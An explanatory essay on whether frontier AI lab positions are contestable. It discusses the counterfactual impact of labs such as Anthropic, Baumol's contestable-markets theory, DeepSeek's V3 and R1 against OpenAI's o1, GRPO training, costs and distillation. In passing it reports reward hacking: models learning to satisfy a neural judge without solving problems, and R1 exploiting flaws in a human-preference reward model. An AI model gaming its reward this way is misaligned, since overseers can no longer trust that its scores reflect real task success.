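# Fast followers and the contestability of frontier AI positions

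## What "contestable" means, and two ways of counting a new frontier lab

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has always defended its existence partly on safety grounds, arguing that a careful developer with leading models can do useful things that an outside critic cannot. Opponents answer that it added another competitor to a dangerous race. Both claims depend on how different the frontier of AI would be if a safety-motivated lab had never existed, which nobody can observe.

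Some people think the frontier would look much the same without any one of the leading labs. Developers behind the leaders have often matched them within months, which suggests that a place among the leaders is easy to win and that if one lab had not taken it, another would have. This argument became popular in early 2025 with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that took four months to match OpenAI at step-by-step reasoning, by the BCG Henderson Institute's count. A senior Google engineer had made an earlier version of the argument in a memo that leaked in May 2023, claiming that Google and OpenAI were working in a market without any significant barriers to entry. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) disputed this and argued that the barriers are significant for the most cutting-edge models. Part of the disagreement is about which market is meant, since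 developers can find it easy to enter the market with less advanced models but nearly impossible to enter with the most advanced ones.

The frontier on a given date is the highest general capability that any AI model has reached. Developers sometimes wait months before releasing a new model, so "public frontier" is the better term for the highest capability among released models. A developer holds a frontier position when its newest models are at or very near the frontier.

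Compute is the computing power a developer uses to train, test and run its models. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres and accounts for much of the cost of frontier work, so whether a developer could enter often depends on whether it could pay.

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some developers keep the weights secret and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and anybody with the hardware can run or modify these open-weight models. A newcomer can therefore start from a trained model instead of training one from scratch. Another shortcut is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This requires access to the other model's outputs but not its weights.

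Lag is the time between when the first model reaches a capability level and when a follower's model reaches it. If one company reaches the level in January and another in July, the second company's lag is six months. A fast follower is a developer with a short lag. Measuring lag requires a common scale, and one candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.

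### The slot account and the additive account

On the slot account, the world has room for only so many leading AI developers, perhaps because few companies can raise the money or buy the chips, or because customers will support only a handful of suppliers. A new lab then takes a place that another developer would have held. Anyone who accepts this account should judge the lab against its replacement, the developer that would otherwise have done the same work.

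People who call a frontier lab's position contestable often think of the lab as a middleman between investors who want to fund frontier research and researchers who want to be paid to do it. They reason that if one company does not fill that role, another will. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a similar argument from safety-conscious developers, who commonly say that it makes no difference whether they stop, "because someone else will just build it instead".

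In the additive account, a new lab joins the existing ones without displacing any of them, so its safety research, its capability research and the pressure it puts on rivals all add to what would have happened without it. People have used this account to argue both for and against Anthropic.

In the discussion under *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a running series of short forum posts, one participant defended the company on additive grounds. They put spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion and spending on AI capabilities at $200 billion, and reasoned that a company which adds comparable effort to both should speed up safety more. An extra billion dollars on each side would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capability spending by 0.5%. But these are a commenter's round numbers, and the conclusion depends on the lab dividing its effort roughly evenly, which the participant assumed but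 did not show. Another participant objected that money is the wrong measure. On this view, making AI systems safe is much harder than making them capable, twenty-two years of work on safety have produced little, and most people who work on it have no plan for keeping their insights from also helping capability research. Despite their disagreement, both participants treat the new lab's effort as an addition to the world's total.

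The additive case against Anthropic is the more familiar one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, set it out in a post about leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic. The worry is that frontier companies, including Anthropic, do harm by default because they intensify the race, bring dangerous systems closer and may one day deploy them. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but he thinks that frontier companies are unusually well placed to take certain good actions, that Anthropic is unusually likely to take them, and that their value outweighs Anthropic's marginal contribution to the race. When he imagines the AI landscape with and without Anthropic, he feels worse about the one without it, though he is less sure of this verdict than he would like to be. This is the right comparison, but its result depends heavily on what one assumes would exist in Anthropic's place.

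A little notation makes the dependence visible. Let *d* be the number of other developers that would have held a frontier position but for the new lab. The slot account sets *d* at 1 and the additive account sets it at 0. Let *v(L)* be the value, good and bad together, of what the new lab does from its position, let *v(R)* be the same for a developer that it displaces, and let *e* be the value of whatever changes the lab causes in everyone else's behaviour. The lab's overall effect is then

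*v(L)* − *d* · *v(R)* + *e*

and the frontier has 1 − *d* more developers than it would otherwise have had. Two people can agree completely about how Anthropic behaves and still disagree about its effect, because one of them has assumed a high *d* and the other a low one. Nothing forces the choice between 0 and 1, either. As an expected number *d* could be 0.3, if a rival would probably have fallen short in any case. It could even be negative, if the new lab's success tempted others to enter.

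A lab that was never founded is also a different case from a lab that closes tomorrow. Had Anthropic never existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, and investors would have had years to back somebody else. If it closed now, its staff and customers would all become available to competitors at once, and its published methods would remain public. *A frontier AI company should shut down* rejects the refrain because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that declared its own product too dangerous to build might prompt governments to act and persuade rivals that coordination is possible, even if others kept building. A commenter below the post doubted that this would work for anyone except OpenAI or Anthropic, since the public would take a lesser lab's announcement as an excuse for its losses. A lab that never existed could not send such a signal, so evidence about one case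 does not automatically apply to the other.

### Contestable markets

"Contestable" is a term from industrial economics. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed the theory in their 1982 book, *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure*. They focused on how easily an outsider could enter a market, whereas economists had tended to rank markets by the number of firms in them, with monopoly as the worst case and many competitors as the best. In *Contestable Markets*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Baumol (1982) defined a contestable market as one in which entry is absolutely free and exit is absolutely costless.

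The definition requires entrants to have equal access to technology, so that a newcomer can make the same product at the same cost and customers think it just as good. "Free" entry in this sense can still be very expensive, as long as it is no more expensive for the newcomer than for the incumbent.

There must also be no sunk costs, meaning that a firm that leaves can recover what it spent on entering, apart from ordinary wear. Tye (1989) distinguishes these from fixed costs, which stay the same however much a firm produces in a period. A sunk cost is money the firm cannot recover after it leaves. For example, an aircraft is a large fixed cost for an airline, but the airline can sell it or return it to the lessor, whereas it cannot recover what it spent on last year's advertising.

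Entry must also be faster than the incumbent's response. The newcomer slightly undercuts current prices, takes its profit before prices change, and leaves. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry and regards vulnerability to it as the crucial feature of a contestable market.

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. One airline flies a route between two towns, with 100 seats a day. Each seat costs it $50 and it charges $60, for a profit of $1,000 a day. A second airline leases the same type of aircraft, charges $59, fills the plane and earns $900 a day until the first airline cuts its fare. Then it hands the aircraft back. Since anyone could do this, the first airline cannot hold its fare much above $50 for long, even while it is the only carrier on the route. Now suppose that the second airline must first spend $30,000 on publicity and training that it will never get back. Entry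 pays only if the first airline takes more than 33 days to respond. In general a hit-and-run entrant comes out ahead when

(*p* − *c*) · *q* · *T* > *S*

where *p* is the entrant's price, *c* its cost per unit, *q* the quantity it sells each day, *T* the number of days before the incumbent responds and *S* the sunk cost. An incumbent that can cut its fare overnight has little to fear from anyone with a substantial *S*.

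A market with a single seller can therefore be perfectly contestable, and the number of firms doesn't show whether a market is contestable. In Baumol's theory, that number depends on costs and demand. If a factory's cost per unit is lowest at 10,000 units a year and customers want 50,000 units, the industry ends up with five firms. Those five places resemble slots, because a sixth firm cannot last unless one of the five leaves. But the number of slots changes with demand, and at 80,000 units there is room for eight firms.

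A further result concerns who keeps a place once the market grows. Baumol considers a single producer that serves all demand more cheaply than any group of rivals could. Customers want *y₁* units in the first period and a larger number, *y₂*, in the second. Capacity for *y* units costs *K(y)* to build, and large plants cost less per unit than small ones. Building everything in advance would leave too much plant idle for too long, so the producer builds *y₁* first and adds the remainder later. To cover its costs its prices must satisfy

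*p₁y₁* + *p₂y₂* ≥ *K(y₁)* + *K(y₂ − y₁)*.

It must also keep out a rival that would build *y₁* once and sell that amount in both periods, which requires

*p₁y₁* + *p₂y₁* ≤ *K(y₁)*.

Subtracting the second condition from the first leaves *p₂(y₂ − y₁)* ≥ *K(y₂ − y₁)*. The second-period price must at least cover the unit cost of the small addition, which is higher than the unit cost of one big new plant. A newcomer can therefore wait for the second period, build capacity for all of *y₂* from nothing, charge slightly less and still make a profit, so no set of prices protects the incumbent. The newcomer needs no better technology, and its entry wastes resources because it duplicates existing plant.

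Frontier AI also combines fast-growing demand with heavy capital spending, so the result suggests, but does not show, that its leaders might lose their places to rivals no better than they are. Baumol says his sketch leaves out bankruptcy, the depreciation of equipment, and the entrant's fear that the incumbent will respond by cutting prices. Those omissions matter a great deal when the equipment is chips and the competitors are spending billions in borrowed or invested money.

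The main objection to the theory is that hardly any real market meets its conditions. Baumol conceded this in the address, where he wrote that real markets are "rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable" and offered the idea as a benchmark. Early reviewers were more critical. *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig's Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure* (Amavilah, 2012), a graduate seminar paper written in 1989 and posted unaltered in 2012, collects their reactions. Michael Spence and William Brock doubted all three assumptions. Firms that sell nearly identical products often make them in different ways. Fixed costs, which the theory allows, usually bring sunk costs with them, and the two are hard to separate in practice. The assumption that incumbents respond slowly resembles a game in which one player always moves first. Richard Gilbert, another economist in Amavilah's survey, concluded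 that potential competition is important but perhaps less so than the theory implies, and that established firms sometimes respond to it aggressively.

We should therefore treat contestability among AI developers as a matter of degree. A frontier position is contestable to the extent that others can enter quickly and without large costs that they cannot recover. Whether entrants have equal technology depends on how methods spread through published papers, open weights, distillation and employees who change jobs. Entrants' costs are only partly sunk. A company that gives up can rent out or sell its chips, at some price, but it cannot recover the compute it spent on a disappointing model, and even a good model loses value as the frontier advances. The leader can respond to entry by cutting its price or, if it has already trained its next model, by releasing that model, in which case the newcomer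 has matched an outdated one.

The theory of contestable markets also doesn't fit neatly with the question of whether another lab would have replaced a missing one. In an ideal contestable market, the threat of entry is enough to discipline the incumbent even if nobody enters, whereas replacement requires an actual entrant. A leading lab could keep its prices low for fear of cheap followers even if none of them could have trained the leading model. Fierce price competition in AI is therefore rather weak evidence that a missing frontier lab would have had a successor.

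### Four meanings of catching up

News reports say that a developer has "caught up" in at least four situations, and it is worth keeping them apart.

The easiest thing for a follower to do is match a level the leader reached earlier, for example by releasing a model this year that is as good as the leader's model from last year. Lag measures how long this takes. A follower can do this without getting any closer to the leader. If the leader gains one point a month on an index, and a follower starts six points behind and gains at the same rate, the follower will reach each of the leader's levels six months later and never hold a frontier position.

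To reach the current frontier, the follower must improve faster than the leader for a while. In the example, it would have to gain one and a half points a month for a year to catch up. Reaching one old frontier level quickly does not show that it can do this, particularly if it did so by copying what the leader had already worked out.

Overtaking the leader is even harder than catching up, because a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy. It has to find the next improvement itself and pay for the experiments that fail.

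The last meaning concerns everything a leader has apart from its model: customers, staff and influence on policy. A follower with an equally good model may lack the contracts, senior researchers or standing with governments. A follower with a weaker model may win customers if it is cheap enough. The BCG Henderson Institute expects this to happen because few users and businesses will need to keep paying for the latest model while affordable ones are good enough. Policy influence is harder to pass on than customers are. A rival could match every benchmark score without doing any of the things Carlsmith gives as examples of what a frontier company is well placed to do, such as modelling good practice in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of danger, and supporting suitable regulation.

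### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that any one lab matters little now goes as follows.

1. Capabilities spread within months: soon after one developer reaches a new level, others reach it too.
2. So many developers can contest the frontier.
3. So if a lab had been missing, another developer would soon have replaced it.
4. So one lab's presence at the frontier matters little, whether it takes a slot or adds a competitor.

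Each "so" is a step that could fail. Premise 1 is about speed and mechanism. The next three sections examine it, covering first DeepSeek's models and the spread of open weights and methods, then distillation, then estimates of the lag. Averages can mislead because the lag may be short on benchmarks but longer on long or unfamiliar tasks, and because a follower that relies on a rival's outputs is in a different position from one that could have got there alone.

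The step to premise 2 is from matching an earlier level to reaching the current one. Even if a dozen developers can match an earlier level, perhaps only three can reach the current one. A later section, on who can contest the lead, is about how many have the compute, money and staff for a real attempt.

Premise 3 assumes that followers would be as fast with one of the leaders gone as they have been so far. Losing a leader might slow them down if they are fast because someone else has shown that a method works, but it would not if several developers were about to find the method anyway. Some people in the industry have made strong claims about this. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, for example, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that if safety-minded people withdrew, others would take up the capital and much of the talent. A separate section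 discusses whether followers would advance without a leader.

Premise 4 requires assumptions beyond the first three premises. On the slot account, the lab's effect shrinks towards nothing only if its replacement would have behaved, and affected everyone else, in much the same way. A replacement that reaches the same capability may still test less, publish less or lobby for different laws. On the additive account, the lab displaces no developer whose effect could be subtracted, so the argument must assume that one more competitor in a crowded field adds very little pressure and has very little effect of any other kind. These two assumptions need separate evidence. The word "soon" in premise 3 also matters, because a replacement that arrives eight months late leaves eight months in which the frontier is different, and the argument has to include an estimate of how much those months matter.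 The sections on how contestability changes the two accounts and on the value of a short lead discuss these points.

The premises also apply to both Anthropic's defenders and its critics. A defender who says that Anthropic did not speed up the race, because someone else would have taken its place, is relying on premise 3. The same premise counts against any good that Anthropic claims to do merely by being at the frontier, so the defender has to show that Anthropic acts differently from whoever would have taken its place. A critic who calls Anthropic's safety work redundant because someone else would have done it has to concede that someone else would have done the harm too.

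## DeepSeek's 2025 models, open weights and reproduced methods

The usual evidence for premise 1, that capabilities spread within months, comes from reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 on several of the same tests, and published the model's weights and an account of how it was made.

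Selling a product reveals something about the method behind it, even when the company keeps that method secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how methods reach rivals when researchers gossip, change employers, or reconstruct an innovation from public information. Epoch also suspects a "four minute mile" effect, named after the running record that others soon matched after Roger Bannister set it, in which labs stop wondering whether something is possible once a rival has done it and put their effort into doing it too.

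### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a reward makes successful behaviour more likely. The training worked on the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the first one failed.

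Two graphs were probably more useful to rivals. They showed that o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and also rose as the model spent longer on each problem. Competitors could see that the approach worked and which two quantities to increase. On the 2024 competition, o1 solved 74% of problems in a single attempt, against 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains to a new algorithm rather than to much more training compute, so a developer with fewer chips could hope to copy them.

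OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model. It published a few of o1-preview's chains of thought as samples but showed users only a summary. Its reasons for hiding the full text included "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring it for signs of manipulation. The competitive reason was serious because, as Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* points out, a limited amount of further training on such transcripts is enough to turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner.

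### How DeepSeek built V3

Reinforcement learning can only reward a good answer if the model sometimes produces one, so DeepSeek first needed a strong ordinary model. It released one, V3, in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with large parts of its network split into separate blocks called experts. Each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In a typical layer, a router scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds their score-weighted outputs to that of one more expert, which handles every token.

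If the router kept choosing the same experts, the chips holding the others would sit idle. Developers had usually prevented this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a bias to each expert's score, lowering the bias after training steps in which the expert was overloaded and raising it after steps in which the expert was underused. The bias affected which experts the router picked but not how much their outputs counted. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and compressed what the model stores about earlier text, a technique it had already tried in V2, the previous model.

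The saving from using few parameters at a time is easy to work out. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

By the same rule, a model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed about eighteen times as much.

### From V3 to R1

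*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models that DeepSeek trained on top of V3's base version. The company trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. It gave the model questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer could check, and told it to write its reasoning before its final answer. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solutions and ran code against tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because in large-scale training the model tends to learn to score well with such a judge without solving the problem.

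The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in earlier work. For each question the model writes a group of *n* answers, which earn rewards *r₁*, …, *rₙ*. Each answer then gets an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r₁*, …, *rₙ*)) / std(*r₁*, …, *rₙ*)

where std is the standard deviation. DeepSeek used groups of sixteen. Suppose that four of the sixteen answers are correct and earn 1 while the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been about 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question gets a strong push. If all sixteen are right or all sixteen are wrong, no answer stands out and the model has nothing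 to learn from the question.

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Let *ρᵢ* be the probability that the updated model gives to answer *i*, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the answer. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(*ρᵢAᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *Aᵢ*)

minus a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The clip function holds *ρᵢ* between the two limits, so a single good answer cannot pull the model too far in one update.

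The common alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will receive. This model is usually about as large as the first. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with PPO's default settings, but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage was therefore more that it needed less memory, computation and tuning than that it produced a better final result.

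R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. OpenAI had described similar behaviour in o1, and DeepSeek produced it without training the model on human-written reasoning at this stage. But V3's training data already contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of its web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

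R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base version, trained it on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning again. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other tasks. It then trained the base version on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

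DeepSeek therefore didn't need to know OpenAI's algorithm. Epoch AI thinks the company had developed most of the ingredients gradually during 2024, and that most of the difficulty was in having a base model as good as V3. The o1 model provided evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning would be worth the effort.

### R1 against o1

DeepSeek ran its own tests of R1 but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. It compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, which was somewhat better at mathematics than the version OpenAI had described in September.

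| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | code editing in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

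R1's leads in the first three rows are tiny. On a fifteen-question AIME paper, 0.6 percentage points is less than a tenth of a question. The software result is also weak evidence that DeepSeek had caught up in reasoning, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older, non-reasoning model from Anthropic, beat both models with 50.8%. DeepSeek says its filters could not catch paraphrased test questions in the training data, so scores on benchmarks published before 2024 may be too high.

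R1 was clearly behind in the last three rows. On GPQA it scored below even the 77.3% that OpenAI reported for o1 in September. The large gap on SimpleQA came partly from the base model, since V3 scored 24.9% and GPT-4o 38.2%. Copying a method for training a model to reason does not add facts that the base model never learned. DeepSeek also reports that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that it had received little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run.

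Epoch AI counted eleven benchmarks with scores for both OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and found o1 ahead on six. It judged o1 slightly better overall, since companies tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models, but thought the two were comparable for most uses. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $60. Epoch attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

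DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. That gap understates the lag, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. The company had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. Some followers may have been much faster than DeepSeek. Epoch reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement, though Anthropic had by then released nothing that outsiders could check.

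### What the models cost

DeepSeek reports that the final training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, this comes to $5.576 million, which news reports rounded to $5.6 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure excludes the cost of earlier research and of experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and overheads.

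*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that DeepSeek's training cost was one-fiftieth that of comparable models. This ratio means little unless the figure for those models, like DeepSeek's, covers a single training run at an assumed GPU rental price.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating the cost of even the final training run. Epoch AI found no sign of this. It thought the cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design, because the chips ran at only about 23% of their theoretical speed. The general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), applied to the model's size and training data, predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number.

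The experiments could easily have cost more than the final run. Epoch AI compared research spending at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed theirs to list on the stock market. At all three, final training runs accounted for less than half of the compute used for research and development. In theory, a follower should need fewer experiments than a leader. MiniMax's figures fit this but Z.ai's don't, and Epoch calls the evidence inconclusive.

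DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000 for 147,000 chip-hours, most of which were used for R1-Zero. This figure again excludes preparatory experiments, which the company ran on a smaller model. According to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*, R1 was the first large language model to go through peer review. That should give readers more confidence in the technical description, but peer reviewers do not audit a company's spending.

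Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, including V3, and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The estimate for R1 is fairly solid. Epoch guessed that the model generated 65,536 answers per training step during reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek later reported 512, but correcting this would lower the total only modestly because most of the compute went into V3. The estimate for o1 assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute afterwards, and OpenAI's announcement contains no information that could be used to check either assumption. DeepSeek may well have used a tenth of OpenAI's training compute, but the true ratio could be several times larger or smaller.

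### What published weights let the next developer skip

DeepSeek released R1's weights under the permissive MIT licence and also published V3's. A developer that wants its own reasoning model can start from V3's base version and skip 2.664 million chip-hours of initial training, about eighteen times as many as DeepSeek then used to train R1. A developer that only wants to adapt a reasoning model can start from R1 and skip that additional training as well.

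The papers also save developers from repeating failed experiments and finding settings by trial and error, as they would have to with the weights alone. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the learning rates, the number of answers per question and the exact reward rules. It explains that a low value of *ε* in the GRPO formula hurt performance while a high one risked making training unstable, and that DeepSeek settled on 10. It also reports that long training against a model of human preferences had led R1 to exploit that model's flaws, so DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps.

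*Assembly of Experts* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had released six models with V3's architecture by the end of May 2025, including one that specialised in proving theorems. The paper also presents a way for outsiders to construct new variants from these models using little compute.

DeepSeek did not release its training data, so nobody could repeat the initial training exactly or improve on it from the same materials. A company that built on V3's weights in January 2025 also inherited whatever lag V3 had behind the frontier, and then needed time for its own work. The supply of open weights depends on commercial decisions that companies can reverse. Epoch AI reports that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1, while Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

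### Small reproductions

Many groups tried to reproduce reasoning models with far fewer resources than DeepSeek had used. *s1* (2025) trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 worked examples. The resulting model outperformed o1-preview on reasoning tests, and training on all 59,000 available examples added little improvement. To control how long the model worked on a problem, *s1* either cut it off at a fixed length or made it continue by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop.

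The *s1* results seemed to reproduce the second of OpenAI's graphs, in which accuracy rises with time spent on a problem. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that most of the effect came from forcing the model to stop early, which made it do worse. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results because the model could switch back and forth between solutions. Models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, by contrast, could exceed their previous best when they worked for longer. So *s1* matched some of the scores of OpenAI's early reasoning model, but it did not reproduce the improvement with longer reasoning that had made the method so promising.

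Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives compute figures for two companies' reasoning models. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning had only 90 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 64 problems and eight answers per problem. Epoch estimates that this took less than 10²⁰ FLOP, under 0.01% of the compute for the model's initial training, yet the model had impressive benchmark scores. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, built from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, scored about as well as R1 and o1 after 140,000 H100 hours of reinforcement learning. At the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed, that would cost $280,000, almost the same as R1's training.

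At the smallest scale, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) describes a training run that finished within 24 hours on four Nvidia A40 chips, or at most 96 chip-hours. The researchers started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and adapted code from open-r1, a public reproduction of DeepSeek's work by the AI company Hugging Face. They had room for only six answers per step, each limited to 4,096 tokens, while DeepSeek allowed 32,768 or more.

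All of these projects benefited from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Nvidia used outputs from R1, Microsoft used outputs from OpenAI's o3-mini, and the researchers working with the 1.5-billion-parameter model started from a version already trained on R1's outputs. The projects' costs therefore show how cheaply someone can follow once a good reasoning model is available, but they are a poor guide to the cost of making the first one.

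The reproduction of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a better test of what a team can do with little more than a description. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, and before DeepMind had published the details, a small academic team built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team knew the general design, such as the use of related protein sequences as input, but not the specific architecture or training techniques.

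Epoch read the average scores off a chart as 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, where 100% is a perfect match with the real structures. RoseTTAFold, the academic system, therefore fell short of a perfect match by twice as much. It had used roughly half the compute, 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹, and nobody knows how much of the gap more compute would have closed. The two teams published their papers on the same day, 15 July 2021. DeepMind's secrecy had delayed its competitors by less than a year, but DeepMind still had the better system when the papers came out.

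### How near the frontier DeepSeek stayed

R1 matched o1 just as OpenAI was moving past it. By the end of January 2025 OpenAI had announced o3, a much more capable model trained with ten times as much compute as o1. That comparison almost certainly counts only the reasoning stage. In an essay that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry was at a "crossover point". He wrote that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were hurrying to spend hundreds of millions. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had an interest in playing R1 down, but DeepSeek's own figure of $294,000 supports his claim that this stage was still cheap. Two tenfold increases would bring it to about $29 million, and a third to nearly $300 million. R1 is therefore evidence of how quickly a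 follower can copy a method while it is new and cheap to use.

Shortly after R1's release, Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs, based on V3 rather than R1. Most of the later evidence concerns Chinese developers as a group. In April 2026, Epoch found that they had not fallen far behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and thought this was because the difference in compute had not changed much either. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI (Z.ai), suggested that the gap might be widening.

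Epoch doubts that copied methods can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. OpenAI and Google can also copy DeepSeek, by reading its papers and applying its efficiency improvements to much larger training runs.

This evidence supports a narrower form of Premise 1 fairly well. A new method spread within months even though its inventor kept it secret, and several labs besides DeepSeek released reasoning models soon after o1. But the match with o1 was closest on problems with checkable answers, and DeepSeek, the best-known follower, had spent the previous year building what it needed. A company without a model like V3 could not have done the same in four months, at least until DeepSeek published one.

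The number of groups that reproduced reasoning on a small budget is a poor guide for premise 2, since they all relied on models that others had trained. The contenders for the lead are the developers that could have built both V3 and a successor that matched o3, and R1 shows at most that DeepSeek could build V3.

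## Training on a rival model's outputs

The cheap reproductions of reasoning models all used answers from a stronger model. A follower can do the same on a far larger scale by sending questions to a rival's paid service and training on the answers. If this is the main reason capabilities spread within months, premise 1 holds only while the leaders keep selling access to their best models and cannot stop competitors from collecting the answers.

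In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. A developer can give its own student everything the teacher computes, whereas a competitor usually gets only the teacher's text.

### Matching probabilities and matching text

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token it gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability, and then it picks one. In the form of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularised in 2015, the student learns to reproduce all of these probabilities. Let *pₜ(v)* be the teacher's probability for token *v* at position *t*, given the prompt and the text so far, and let *qₜ(v)* be the student's. Training reduces the loss

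*L*(full) = Σₜ Σᵥ *pₜ(v)* · log(*pₜ(v)* / *qₜ(v)*)

which is zero when student and teacher agree on every token at every position. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that the teacher's less likely choices have more influence.

A company that buys access to the teacher usually sees only *yₜ*, the token that the teacher picked at each position. It can still train the student to make those tokens more likely, by reducing

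*L*(text) = −Σₜ log *qₜ(yₜ)*

Suppose that only three tokens could come next. The teacher gives them probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The full loss, which compares all three probabilities, is 0.08, and training on it moves all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The text loss uses only the token the teacher picked. It is 0.69 if the teacher picked the most likely token, 0.92 if it picked the second and 2.30 if it picked the third. A student that only ever saw the most likely token would learn to write it every time.

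The text loss averages 0.83, which is 0.75 more than the full loss. That difference depends only on the teacher, so with enough samples both losses push the student in the same direction. The student needs many more examples when it learns from text. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text alone, but companies and governments now use the word that way.

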